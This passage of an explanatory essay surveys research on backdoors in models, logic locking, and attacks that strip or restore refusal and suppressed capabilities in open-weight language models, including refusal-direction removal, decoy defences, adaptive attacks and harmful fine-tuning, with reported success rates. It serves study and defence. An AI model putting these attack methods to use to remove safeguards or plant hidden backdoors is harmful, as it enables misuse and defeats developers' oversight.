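Hiding a backdoor from a bank that can read every weight is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible only for particular kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes data through a layer of randomly chosen weights and trains only what comes after. The dishonest company trains the model on the bank's data using the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers. Without the key, no efficient inspector can distinguish the result from an honest model,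 even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed something similar for networks with one hidden layer of simple neurons, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

In the random-features case, the bank knows that only the random layer can contain the backdoor, because the company did everything else honestly. Knowing this doesn't help the bank without the key.

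These theorems don't fit a trained language model, which has many layers. The 2022 proofs also need weights that come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses. Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to much larger networks by using iO, so their constructions carry its computational overhead. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursues a different, statistical form of undetectability in networks with many layers. Others have built backdoors into transformers, the networks behind most language models. No efficient attacker can trigger these backdoors without the key, even with access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), that construction still falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might notice the backdoor. All of these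 results hide a rule for when a model should change its answer, which is much smaller than knowledge of virology.

Training on examples, the usual way to put a backdoor into a language model, can't hide the backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule until the model learns which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better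 than chance.

Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which access to the weights alone doesn't provide. This assumption matters for a developer who trains a model to release a capability only when the input contains a secret marker, as in *Mark, Don't Erase*. The model learns the marker from examples, so the developer can't claim cryptographic protection for it. But the theorem doesn't cover a thief who has never seen a working marker, and such a thief might or might not find one.

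### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't find a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. The 2022 paper examines adding random noise to each input, which can drown out the small changes that trigger a backdoor. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. Further training is not reliable either, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

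*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a provable method for some simpler tasks. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. In one example, a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and for 45 − 80, which gives 65 because the program wraps around at 100. The user then has the program add 17 and 65, which gives 82, the right answer. All three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result soon makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

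The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, so that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs make no assumptions about the suspect model, even if it is malicious, and the method does not look inside it. Nobody has shown that answers about virology have such a structure, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real systems. Still, for the tasks covered by the proofs, perfectly hiding a backdoor's location does not protect it. Hiding vendors' keys in white-box programs likewise did not protect them from the attack that required no knowledge of the program's layout.

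### Locked circuits

Chip designers have tried a technique called logic locking, which looks more like deleting a capability from a model. They often send an outside factory the complete circuit diagram, called a netlist, which the factory could copy. Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, which the designer loads only after the factory has made the chip.

Software broke early circuit locks by comparing the locked design with a working chip and eliminating wrong keys in large batches. Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key causes errors for very few inputs, so each comparison eliminates very few keys. But a separate unit in these newer designs did the locking, and an attacker who found it could remove it and keep the working circuit.

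"Stripped functionality" designs were meant to prevent this by removing some of the correct behavior from the circuit itself. Suppose a circuit has four input bits and the designer picks 1011 as the key. The factory gets a circuit whose output is wrong for 1011 and right for the other 15 inputs. A separate restore unit compares each input with the loaded key and flips the output when they match. Loading 1011 corrects the error, while loading a wrong key such as 0110 leaves it in place and adds a second error at 0110. Cutting out the restore unit no longer helps, because the error at 1011 remains.

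But the missing function had left a trace. To go wrong at exactly 1011, the circuit needs some gates that treat 1011 differently from every other value, and in this design 1011 is the key. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018) argued that any general version of the scheme must leave such traces in the netlist, and used them to recover keys. *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) explains that the attacker in this work is a factory that knows the locking method and its settings. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should expect such an attacker, and the lock should have held as long as the key was secret.

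Structural analysis later located the protection in several other published designs. *KRATT* (2023) applied it to more than one family of locks, with and without a working chip for comparison. *TroLL* (2023) found that designs which looked quite different all had a part that changes the circuit's function and a part that changes it back, so an attacker who had understood one lock knew what to look for in the next. This is an awkward precedent for standardising where a model's capabilities sit.

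Designers responded mostly by making the traces harder to recognise. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) proposed changing the circuit so that the protected inputs no longer stand out, which would force the attacker back to trying every possibility. *CAC 2.0* (2024) added decoys and disguised which inputs were protected. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) still counts locks that confine their errors to a few inputs as vulnerable to inspection of the netlist, and turns to a newer design based on a changing stream of key bits. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns against calling a lock secure because it resists one type of solver.

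The comparison with language models is limited because a stripped circuit may be wrong for only one input in billions, whereas a model without its virology knowledge would fail at a whole subject. An attacker can't restore a whole subject by finding one value in the surrounding circuit, though the surrounding weights might still make the subject easier to relearn.

### A secret place and a secret key

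The locks failed because the designers built the value they meant to withhold into the file they released. A secret location always has this weakness, because the attacker's copy contains everything needed to find it. A properly withheld key is chosen at random and stored outside the file, so studying the file doesn't reveal it.

Encryption is the clearest case. Suppose the developer of Roland and colleagues' model encrypted its virology module before publishing it and kept the key on a separate machine. Even if the documentation gave the module's exact position, an attacker would find 49.2 million weights there that look like random numbers. With a 128-bit key, the attacker would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys to try.

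A location offers far fewer possibilities than a cryptographic key. If each of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 had its own 896 experts, an attacker would have 93 × 896 = 83,328 experts to search, about as many possibilities as a key of 16 or 17 bits. Spreading a capability over several experts would allow vastly more combinations, but an attacker who can test each expert separately doesn't need to try them. The 2016 attack on white-box programs similarly recovered a key one byte at a time. Choosing a new random location for every copy, as operating systems do with memory addresses, would give the location some of the strength of a key, but a published model file has a fixed layout.

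In the earlier formula, encryption makes E, the effort of using a known location, greater than R, the effort of restoring the capability some other way. The attacker will therefore use the other way whether or not the location is public, so publishing it doesn't reduce their work.

The capability must also be unusable without the key. If the module is stored unencrypted in the file and the software only checks for a key before switching it on, anyone with the file can remove the check, however strong the key is. Chip designers moved to stripped functionality for this reason.

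Encryption doesn't raise R, so an attacker can still teach the model the subject again. Using the module also requires having both the key and the decrypted weights on some machine. If that machine belongs to a customer, the developer has the same problem as the television company. The developer can choose a new key for the next release, but anyone who obtains the old key can still open the module in every copy that people have already downloaded.

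## Can attackers find the place without being told, and can it be disguised?

Keeping a capability's location secret protects it only until an attacker finds that location. Publishing the location therefore saves an attacker at most the effort of searching, which is S in the earlier formula. S has fallen almost to zero for refusal, but it is higher and much less certain for knowledge, partly because researchers disagree about whether a subject such as virology has a particular location in an ordinary model.

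### Refusal is easy to find

Researchers have found that refusal in many chat models depends on a few internal directions, which makes it easy to remove. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, report that public tools now automate the whole process on a consumer graphics card, so users need no machine learning expertise. They cite an audit of public repositories that found more than 8,600 open models with altered safeguards, posted from about 1,300 accounts and downloaded tens of millions of times.

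They also tested the standard attack on six undefended models from different families. The models complied with between 1 and 41 percent of harmful requests before the attack and between 66.5 and 90.7 percent after it.

Refusal is probably so easy to find because a model repeats the same behaviour across every forbidden subject. It turns down a question about explosives in much the same way as one about stolen bank cards, which gives anyone studying refusal plenty of examples of the same behaviour. Virology, by contrast, consists of thousands of facts and skills, and each question draws on a different mix of them.

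Later studies reviewed by Muhamed and colleagues found that refusal involves several directions, not the single one described in early work. The studies also found evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In some models refusal depends on a narrow band of layers, while in others many layers can each produce it. These complications matter to people designing defences, but removing refusal still takes few resources.

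### Knowledge is harder to place

The best-known warning about locating knowledge comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they examined causal tracing, a method for working out which layers of a model hold a fact. The method garbles the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restores the model's original activity a few layers at a time. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 when the sentence was intact and 0.001 when it was garbled. The layers where restoring activity raises the probability of "Seattle" most are supposed to hold the fact.

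Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then tried to overwrite each fact at various layers. In most layers, the tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked, and at the layer normally used for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). If tracing had found where the facts were stored, edits should have worked best there. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

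The edits worked well almost everywhere, with average scores above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last. Tracing did predict success in one variant of the task, which was designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. But even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one. Knowing where a particular fact was located therefore added little to a general rule about which layer to edit.

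Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about erasing knowledge. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which the models had to forget. Three published techniques each picked out the 10 percent of storage units (small groups of weights) that seemed most responsible for the unwanted facts, but changing a random 10 percent worked better than changing the units they picked. On a score that rewards forgetting the right facts and keeping the rest, random choice got 0.529 on one model, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three techniques, and 0.582 on the other, against 0.508 to 0.542.

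Lee and colleagues tested whether the techniques had identified the wrong locations. They made models with a known location by training the unwanted facts into a random 10 percent of the units while keeping everything else fixed. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to that region or to another of the same size. Targeting the true location gave no significant advantage with any method on either model. They concluded that no fixed set of weights has to change for a model to forget something.

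In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge on a finer scale, and their result qualifies this one. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, for 1,200 people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5 percent of the eligible weights, which were scattered at random through the model. They then ran three leading unlearning methods and checked whether each had mainly changed the right weights. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

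The best of the three methods scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. A fourth method, which had the true location built in, scored 0.915, and its forgetting lasted longer. After the team trained the models further on other people's details, this method leaked the fewest of the supposedly forgotten email addresses, although for numerical details the best of the other methods did equally well. The comparison is less clean than the one by Lee and colleagues, who changed only the location, because the fourth method also used a different unlearning formula from the others.

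Lee and colleagues measured how much a model initially forgets, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether the knowledge comes back. It seems that changes almost anywhere in a model can stop it from giving an answer, but removing the underlying knowledge may require finding the right weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They located the weights that encode hundreds of individual concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered those weights, but deleting them directly did remove the knowledge.

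Where to look may also depend on which stage of recall matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers where a model looks up a fact from the later layers that extract the answer. It hypothesizes that edits to the lookup layers should hold up better, because an adversary might find another way to extract a fact that still passes through the model. However, when Proud and Fram tested four localization methods, edits guided by them did not clearly outperform edits that ignored location.

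All this work is only indirectly relevant to attackers, because it concerns changing or erasing facts rather than restoring a capability. Still, people who built these methods to find knowledge mostly failed to find it, even when the team checking them knew where it was. An attacker searching an ordinary model for its virology knowledge starts with the same tools. Virology is also a far bigger subject than one person's email address, and it may overlap with biology the attacker doesn't want to disturb.

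A developer who chooses the location during training could make the search even harder. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the weights they had used from their values, and it did barely better than guessing (0.485 against 0.438, where 1 is perfect). There are also far more possible locations, since specifying which 5 percent of a billion weights were chosen takes about 286 million bits, compared with 16 or 17 for the position of one expert in Kimi K3. But the classifier saw only the weights' values, and an attacker can also run the model and test possible locations piece by piece.

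Roland and colleagues' four removable modules are at the other extreme. An attacker could probably identify them from the model's structure even without labels, and could then try them one at a time. The table in the first section used an invented figure of 40 for the search needed to find a module like this, which seems too high for a design with so few modules.

### Are neurons becoming readable?

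These results come from a time when most researchers thought trying to interpret individual neurons was hopeless. A project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading theory was that models represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few to give each concept its own, so researchers trained other programs to separate the concepts.

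Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity count separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and the audits behind these numbers preliminary, and notes that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as a single job.

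Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron they describe is active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and each time it adds the name "John", the right answer to both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

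Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model through its neurons takes no more parts than describing it through the specially trained alternatives. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Alongside it, Goodfire published an atlas of neurons that anyone can browse.

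If neurons are this readable, finding the ones related to a given subject should become much easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose relevant neurons based on their descriptions and outputs. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the task. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. An attacker could presumably use the same search, and wouldn't need to be a specialist if an agent did the work.

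It is unclear how much the effort falls. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model has to keep active for each token to predict text almost as well as before. Across 23 open models, larger ones usually needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply does not test the 90 percent figure, but its results suggest that a reader who understood every neuron would still have a great many to read.

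An attacker who finds the relevant neurons still has to use them to restore the capability. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact. So better interpretability may lower S, the search, but do little to lower E, the effort of using what the search finds. In an ordinary model, where knowledge is spread out, an attacker might have an accurate list of a hundred thousand neurons and no easier way to restore anything.

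If an agent can map an open model in an afternoon, whether the developer publishes a map makes little difference to attackers.

### Planting a decoy

If developers can't make refusal hard to find, they can try using decoys to mislead attackers. Designers of locked circuits used decoys for a similar purpose, and Muhamed and colleagues have tried them on language models.

Their defence, decoy direction optimization, leaves the model's refusal in place. It changes a few neurons that contribute little so that they respond to harmful requests with a large signal unrelated to refusing. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction from the model's response to such requests mostly picks up this signal, so the attacker removes the decoy and the model still refuses.

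The decoy has to be much stronger than the real refusal signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real signal has strength 1 and the decoy, at right angles to it, has strength 10. The attacker's estimate points along the combination of the two, which has length √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05. Its overlap with the real refusal direction is 1/10.05, or about 0.10, so removing the estimated direction takes away only 0.10², or 1 percent, of the real signal. Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1 and the attacker would remove the whole signal.

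Muhamed and colleagues proved a more general limit. If an attacker removes k directions from a single estimate, then

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ),

where σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy signal, ρ is the strength of everything else in the estimate, and ρ_R is the part of ρ that comes from refusal. The limit applies when σ_k is larger than ρ. In the example, ρ and ρ_R are both 1, so the overlap can be at most 1/9, or about 0.11.

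Defending against an attacker who removes several directions at once requires several strong decoys, which have to share a limited amount of strength. A total strength of 10 can go into one decoy or into four with a strength of 5 each. The experiments showed the same trade-off when the decoy neurons were split into four groups instead of one. The simplest attack's success rate rose from 10 to 27 percent, while a broader attack's fell from 5 to 2 percent.

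The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and compared the decoys with defences that retrain the model, including RepBend, ReFAT and Circuit Breakers. The first three columns below show the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after an attack. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that it answered without an attack.

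| Defence | Standard attack | Automated editing of the weights | Adaptive attack, worst case | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Decoys, single-signal version | 1.8 | 18.0 | – | 91.6 |
| Decoys, eight-group version | – | – | 65 | – |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |

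Carefully designed decoys cut the standard attack's success rate from 85.1 to 1.8 percent, while random ones cut it only to 72.3 percent. The defence kept attack success below 10 percent on all six model families in the main comparison. One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics chip, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defences, but each model needs several runs to find good settings.

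The adaptive attacker knows that the defence is in use and keeps revising the estimate. Against this attacker, a version with eight groups of decoys did slightly worse than the best trained defence, letting through 65 percent of requests compared with 58 percent. Neither figure would reassure a developer worried about biological weapons. The attack left the model somewhat worse at conversation. The version with decoys scored 5.82 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack. An attacker would probably accept that if the answers they wanted remained accurate.

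These tests also excluded attackers who fine-tune the model or have a copy from before the decoys were added. A developer can rule out the second case by adding decoys before the first release and keeping the earlier version private. But Muhamed and colleagues also propose that hosting platforms and other distributors apply the defence to models they pass on. If the original model is already public, an attacker can download that version and avoid the decoys.

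### The retest

Proud and Fram tried the decoys on another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to refuse questions about film directors as a harmless stand-in for dangerous questions. They fitted the defence 12 times from different random starting points, then ran the main attack on the five resulting models that had passed earlier checks for refusal and resistance.

The five models refused between 98.6 and 100 percent of the test questions before the attack, and between 0 and 3.1 percent afterwards. All five were versions of the same model, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would fare on others. Muhamed and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, with genuinely harmful requests, and reported 8 percent success for the standard attack. Proud and Fram used an attack optimised to remove refusal from the specific models they were attacking, so the two results don't contradict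 each other. Developers still have to plan for the stronger attack, because attackers are free to choose it.

The attacked models did not recover all their abilities. They answered 0 to 46.4 percent of the film questions correctly, compared with 56.5 to 61.1 percent for models without decoys. But they still ranked the right director first among four candidates 94 to 99 percent of the time, so the knowledge was evidently still there even where they failed to state it.

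Proud and Fram caution against attributing the lost answers to the decoys, because their attack targeted refusal rather than recall and may itself have damaged the model. They also used different questions for the two measurements and kept only attacks that left the models good at choosing among candidate answers. An attack designed to recover the answers might have recovered more of them.

Decoys could also mislead outside auditors. An auditor who wants to confirm that a model has a working refusal mechanism may estimate its location the same way an attacker would. The auditor could then mistake the decoy for the safeguard, or remove the decoy, see the model still refuse, and conclude that its refusal is harder to remove than it is. This is an inference from how the defence works, as the published tests involved attackers, not auditors. A developer could avoid the problem by telling auditors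 about the decoys, but would then have to keep that information from attackers, who would find it useful.

### Spreading refusal out

Defenders can also train a model so that its refusal doesn't depend on a single place that attackers could find. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie and colleagues rebuild a model's refusal by randomly removing the refusal direction during training, which pushes the model to learn other ways to refuse. Proud and Fram describe this kind of defence as spreading refusal across the model's internal activity so that it is harder to isolate.

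In the comparison by Muhamed and colleagues, a trained defence that worked against one attack could fail against another. ReFAT also trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal signal is under attack, and it held the standard attack to a 4.4 percent success rate. It barely helped against automated editing of the weights, which succeeded 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent on the undefended model. RepBend, which reshapes how the model represents harmful requests, held the same editing to 1.3 percent. Muhamed and colleagues think this is probably because RepBend's training distributed refusal over many weights that work together, while their own decoys sit in a few neurons and are easier to target.

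The adaptive attacker succeeded against even RepBend more than half the time. Spreading refusal out makes it harder to isolate, but the attacker can keep estimating and removing what remains. Spreading it out may also do little against fine-tuning. Proud and Fram found that a model trained with a ReFAT-like recipe resisted the type of attack it was trained against, but failed at the smallest amount of fine-tuning they measured.

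Some trained defences made the models much less useful. The original Llama model answered 94.8 percent of harmless questions that sounded alarming, the way a question about "killing" a computer process might. With ReFAT it answered 60.4 percent, and with LAT, another trained defence, it answered 20.8 percent. Customers who are refused that often have a good reason to look for one of the stripped copies.

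When the adaptive attacker began removing refusal from the ReFAT model, the model's conversation score fell as low as 2.46 out of 10, an effect a developer might welcome. Few harmful requests succeeded at that stage, partly because the model could barely hold a conversation. As future work, Proud and Fram propose causing this kind of damage deliberately, by building refusal into the calculations a model needs for its ordinary tasks. An attacker could then know exactly where the refusal was and still be unable to remove it without damaging the capability they wanted.

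## Can attackers restore a suppressed capability without knowing where it is?

Someone can fine-tune a model without knowing what any part of it does. The training software takes an example of the answer the person wants, calculates for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would make that answer more likely, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then repeats this with the next few examples, and each round is called a step. The calculation finds the weights that matter, so an attacker who fine-tunes needs only R, the effort of restoring a capability without knowing where it is.

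Many different sets of weight changes can usually restore a capability. The neuron in the first section had inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, which gave a sum of −2. Suppose the attacker needs a sum of 4. They can get it by raising either the second weight to 1 or the first to 3.5, so locking only the second weight would not stop them. A language model has billions of weights, and researchers have tested whether locking the right ones works any better.

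Researchers have known since at least 2024 that R is often small. That year Łucki and colleagues tested models that had undergone a popular form of unlearning. According to Proud and Fram's summary, fine-tuning on unrelated text was enough to restore the models' scores on the supposedly forgotten subject. Citing that work and a study by Deeb and Roger, Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

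### Locking the layers that matter

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a known place can be defended. Lee, Lee and colleagues, a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied unlearning, fine-tuned six open chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, each on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 to 96 percent of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

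The attacked models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier trained to separate the two in the original model usually still ranked them correctly. The separation was nearly as clear in models that never had safety training, so it probably comes from pretraining. The attack's fine-tuning left it mostly intact but stopped it from leading to a refusal.

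To find out where, the team ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text and copied one layer's complete activity from the original into the attacked model. Copying an early layer made no difference. At a certain depth, refusal came back almost all at once, even though every later layer still contained the attacker's changes. In Llama, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, this happened at layer 15 in all three runs of the main comparison.

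The team then froze layers 0 to 17, more than half the model, and repeated the attack on the layers above. Refusal still fell to 0 to 1 percent, as low as without the freeze. The other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, refused at most 4 percent of requests. Earlier researchers had published sets of safety layers for four more models. Freezing those layers left refusal at 0 to 19 percent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had about the same effect.

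When the team repeated the copying test on the frozen Llama model, copying layers 18, 21 or 24 now did almost nothing, and refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. The attack had disabled refusal in later layers than before. When the team froze only layers 0 to 5, refusal still returned at layer 15, and when they froze everything up to layer 23, it returned at about layer 29 or 30. The shift was smaller in the other models, where refusal returned two to nine layers above the frozen part. The first measurement had correctly found where refusal could be recovered after one particular attack, but a different attack could succeed elsewhere.

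Freezing did reduce the share of answers that a separate model judged unsafe, though the size of the reduction varied widely. The share fell from 94–98 percent to 89–92 percent for Llama, and from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent for OLMo-2-13B. Many of the answers neither refused nor helped. A typical one repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical.

The defender in the experiment could keep a layer frozen during fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, as a service to customers, has that control.

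Freezing can be worthwhile for such a company because it can protect customers who include a few harmful examples by accident, but it won't stop an attacker, who will use more. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model still refused 91 to 96 percent of requests, compared with 0 to 5 percent without the freeze. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. When 5 percent of a customer's training data was harmful, the frozen model refused 74 to 92 percent of requests, but at 15 percent it refused only 8 to 14 percent.

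The team also tried to repair models after an attack by removing the two strongest components of the change in the weights. This brought refusal back to between 76 and 100 percent on four models. On Llama, though, longer training by the attacker cut the benefit to about a third, and an attacker who planned for the repair reduced it to nothing. From these failures Lee and colleagues drew five checks for any defence that relies on a location:

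1. Tell the attacker about it. Both freezing and the repair ended at zero refusal against an attacker who knew the defence.
2. Report the range in which it works. A test with five harmful examples would have made freezing look excellent, and a test with a hundred would have made it look useless.
3. Test harmless requests too. One repair restored refusal to 98 percent, but the model then also refused 66 percent of harmless requests.
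4. Compare it with an equally large intervention that ignores the location. One repair guided by the model's safety training did no better against adaptive attackers than shrinking the whole change by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector built for the repair caught only 3 of 14 cases in which it had failed.

Every attack used at most 100 harmful examples from the same collection. The attacks all targeted refusal, so they don't show whether suppressed knowledge could be restored in the same way.

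Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, suggest that attacks can move so easily because many different changes to a model can restore harmful behaviour. They restricted training to a tiny, randomly chosen slice of the possible changes, and the behaviour still returned in every trial. A random slice would almost always have missed if only a few changes could restore it. In another test, they kept the weights close to their original values. The share of harmful answers still rose from 8 to 73 percent, while the total distance the weights had moved stayed about the same.

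Their own defence keeps the model's final internal state on a few sample requests close to what it was before fine-tuning. It cut the average rate of harmful answers from 70.7 percent to 5.7 percent. But it is an extra rule applied during training, so, like freezing, it protects only models whose owner controls the fine-tuning.

### What counts as removing a skill

Proud and Fram studied knowledge and skills instead of refusal. They wanted a method that a developer could apply to a finished model after a worrying test result, and that would survive release. They wrote their standard for success as two conditions on the edited weights θ:

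damage to other skills ≤ ε, and max M_f(round(a(θ))) ≤ τ.

M_f is the model's score on the unwanted capability when tested with question format f, a is an attack, and "round" converts the weights to the precision at which people use the model. The edit's result is the maximum score across every format and every attack within a fixed budget. If ten attacks leave the score at 5 percent and an eleventh raises it to 60 percent, the result is 60 percent.

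The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, including knowledge of capital cities, recall of invented facts about film directors, and the ability to write Perl. Programming makes a good test because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. An edit had to reduce the model's Perl ability while lowering its scores in two neighbouring languages, Python and Bash, by less than 10 percentage points each. No method they tried met the full standard.

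One problem was knowing when to stop editing. The original Qwen3-8B solved about 94 percent of the Perl problems. As the team edited all 36 layers, its score fell slowly to 45.5 percent and then, within six steps, to 11.4 percent. In three of five further attempts to stop in time, the edit damaged Bash too much before Perl had fallen far enough. The team then added Bash to the material the edit was supposed to preserve, but Bash still failed first in all five new runs.

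Restricting the edit to a single layer made it easier to control. Perl performance declined gradually, and all five runs reached the target without excessive damage, compared with at most two of five when the edit covered more layers. The team had chosen that layer with hindsight. The single-layer edits were still easy to undo, though, and lost at least half their effect after eight training examples, as the first section described.

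### Asking in another way

The team recovered some knowledge without any training. They had trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong city if someone removed the refusal. Both versions refused all 159 test questions. The team then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the protected models about each one, in the form "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" When the right answer was among the suggestions, the protected models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, close to the original model's 96.2 percent.

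This shows that the knowledge was still there, but an attacker would have gained nothing from it here. Across all 159 questions, including those for which the small model never suggested the right answer, the method was right 83.7 percent of the time, while choosing the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2 percent of the time. The method would matter more for a subject on which weaker models can produce plausible answers but can't choose between them.

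Unlearning had a similar weakness. The deepest edits reduced the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions of a geographical statement to between 47 and 60 percent. But when the team ranked the same completions by how strongly the models answered "yes", they found the right answer for every fact tested. A developer who ran only the first test would have greatly overestimated how well the edits worked.

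### Changes that vanish in rounding

Developers usually train a model with high-precision numbers and release it with coarser ones to save memory. Near a weight of 0.0123, the common release format can only store values about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00001 but not one of 0.0001. The format loses any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight.

Rounding a model to its release format can mislead a developer in either direction. In two early Perl runs, the edits looked 2.3 to 7.2 times stronger before the team saved the model in that format than afterwards. Rounding can also weaken attacks. The gentlest attack, which used eight examples, lost about 82 percent of the Perl ability it had recovered, although the uncertainty was large. Stronger attacks kept nearly all the ability they had recovered, so rounding is not a defence. But a tester who tried only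 gentle attacks on the release version might wrongly conclude that the model resisted fine-tuning.

Counting the changes that rounding erases doesn't show how much a model's behavior will shift either. In a separate test on models whose refusal the team had removed, rounding erased 37 to 41 percent of the individual changes, but the number of harmful requests the models answered, out of 200, shifted by at most eight.

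### Looking for the place first

Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding which weights or internal features to edit. In the first, they divided a model's weights into components and looked for those that carried a particular fact. In a test on 34 facts in a model with 67 million weights, weak edits left the facts in place and strong ones damaged other knowledge. The search sometimes turned up the same components for different facts.

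A related method worked somewhat better on film directors. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, deleting the components it found damaged unrelated facts less than deleting random components did. But accuracy on directors fell only from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before the deletions began to damage facts about other films. An edit that ignored location lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, although the team didn't check how much other damage it had done by then.

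The third method, PISCES, edits features connected with a concept, here Harry Potter or Ireland. Fine-tuning restored knowledge of the concept in most of the comparison models, which had undergone ordinary unlearning, but not in the PISCES models. However, several models also resisted recovery when the same kind of edit was applied to randomly chosen features, so the resistance may have come from the type of edit and had little to do with its location. The random comparisons were incomplete, and Proud and Fram therefore call the result inconclusive.

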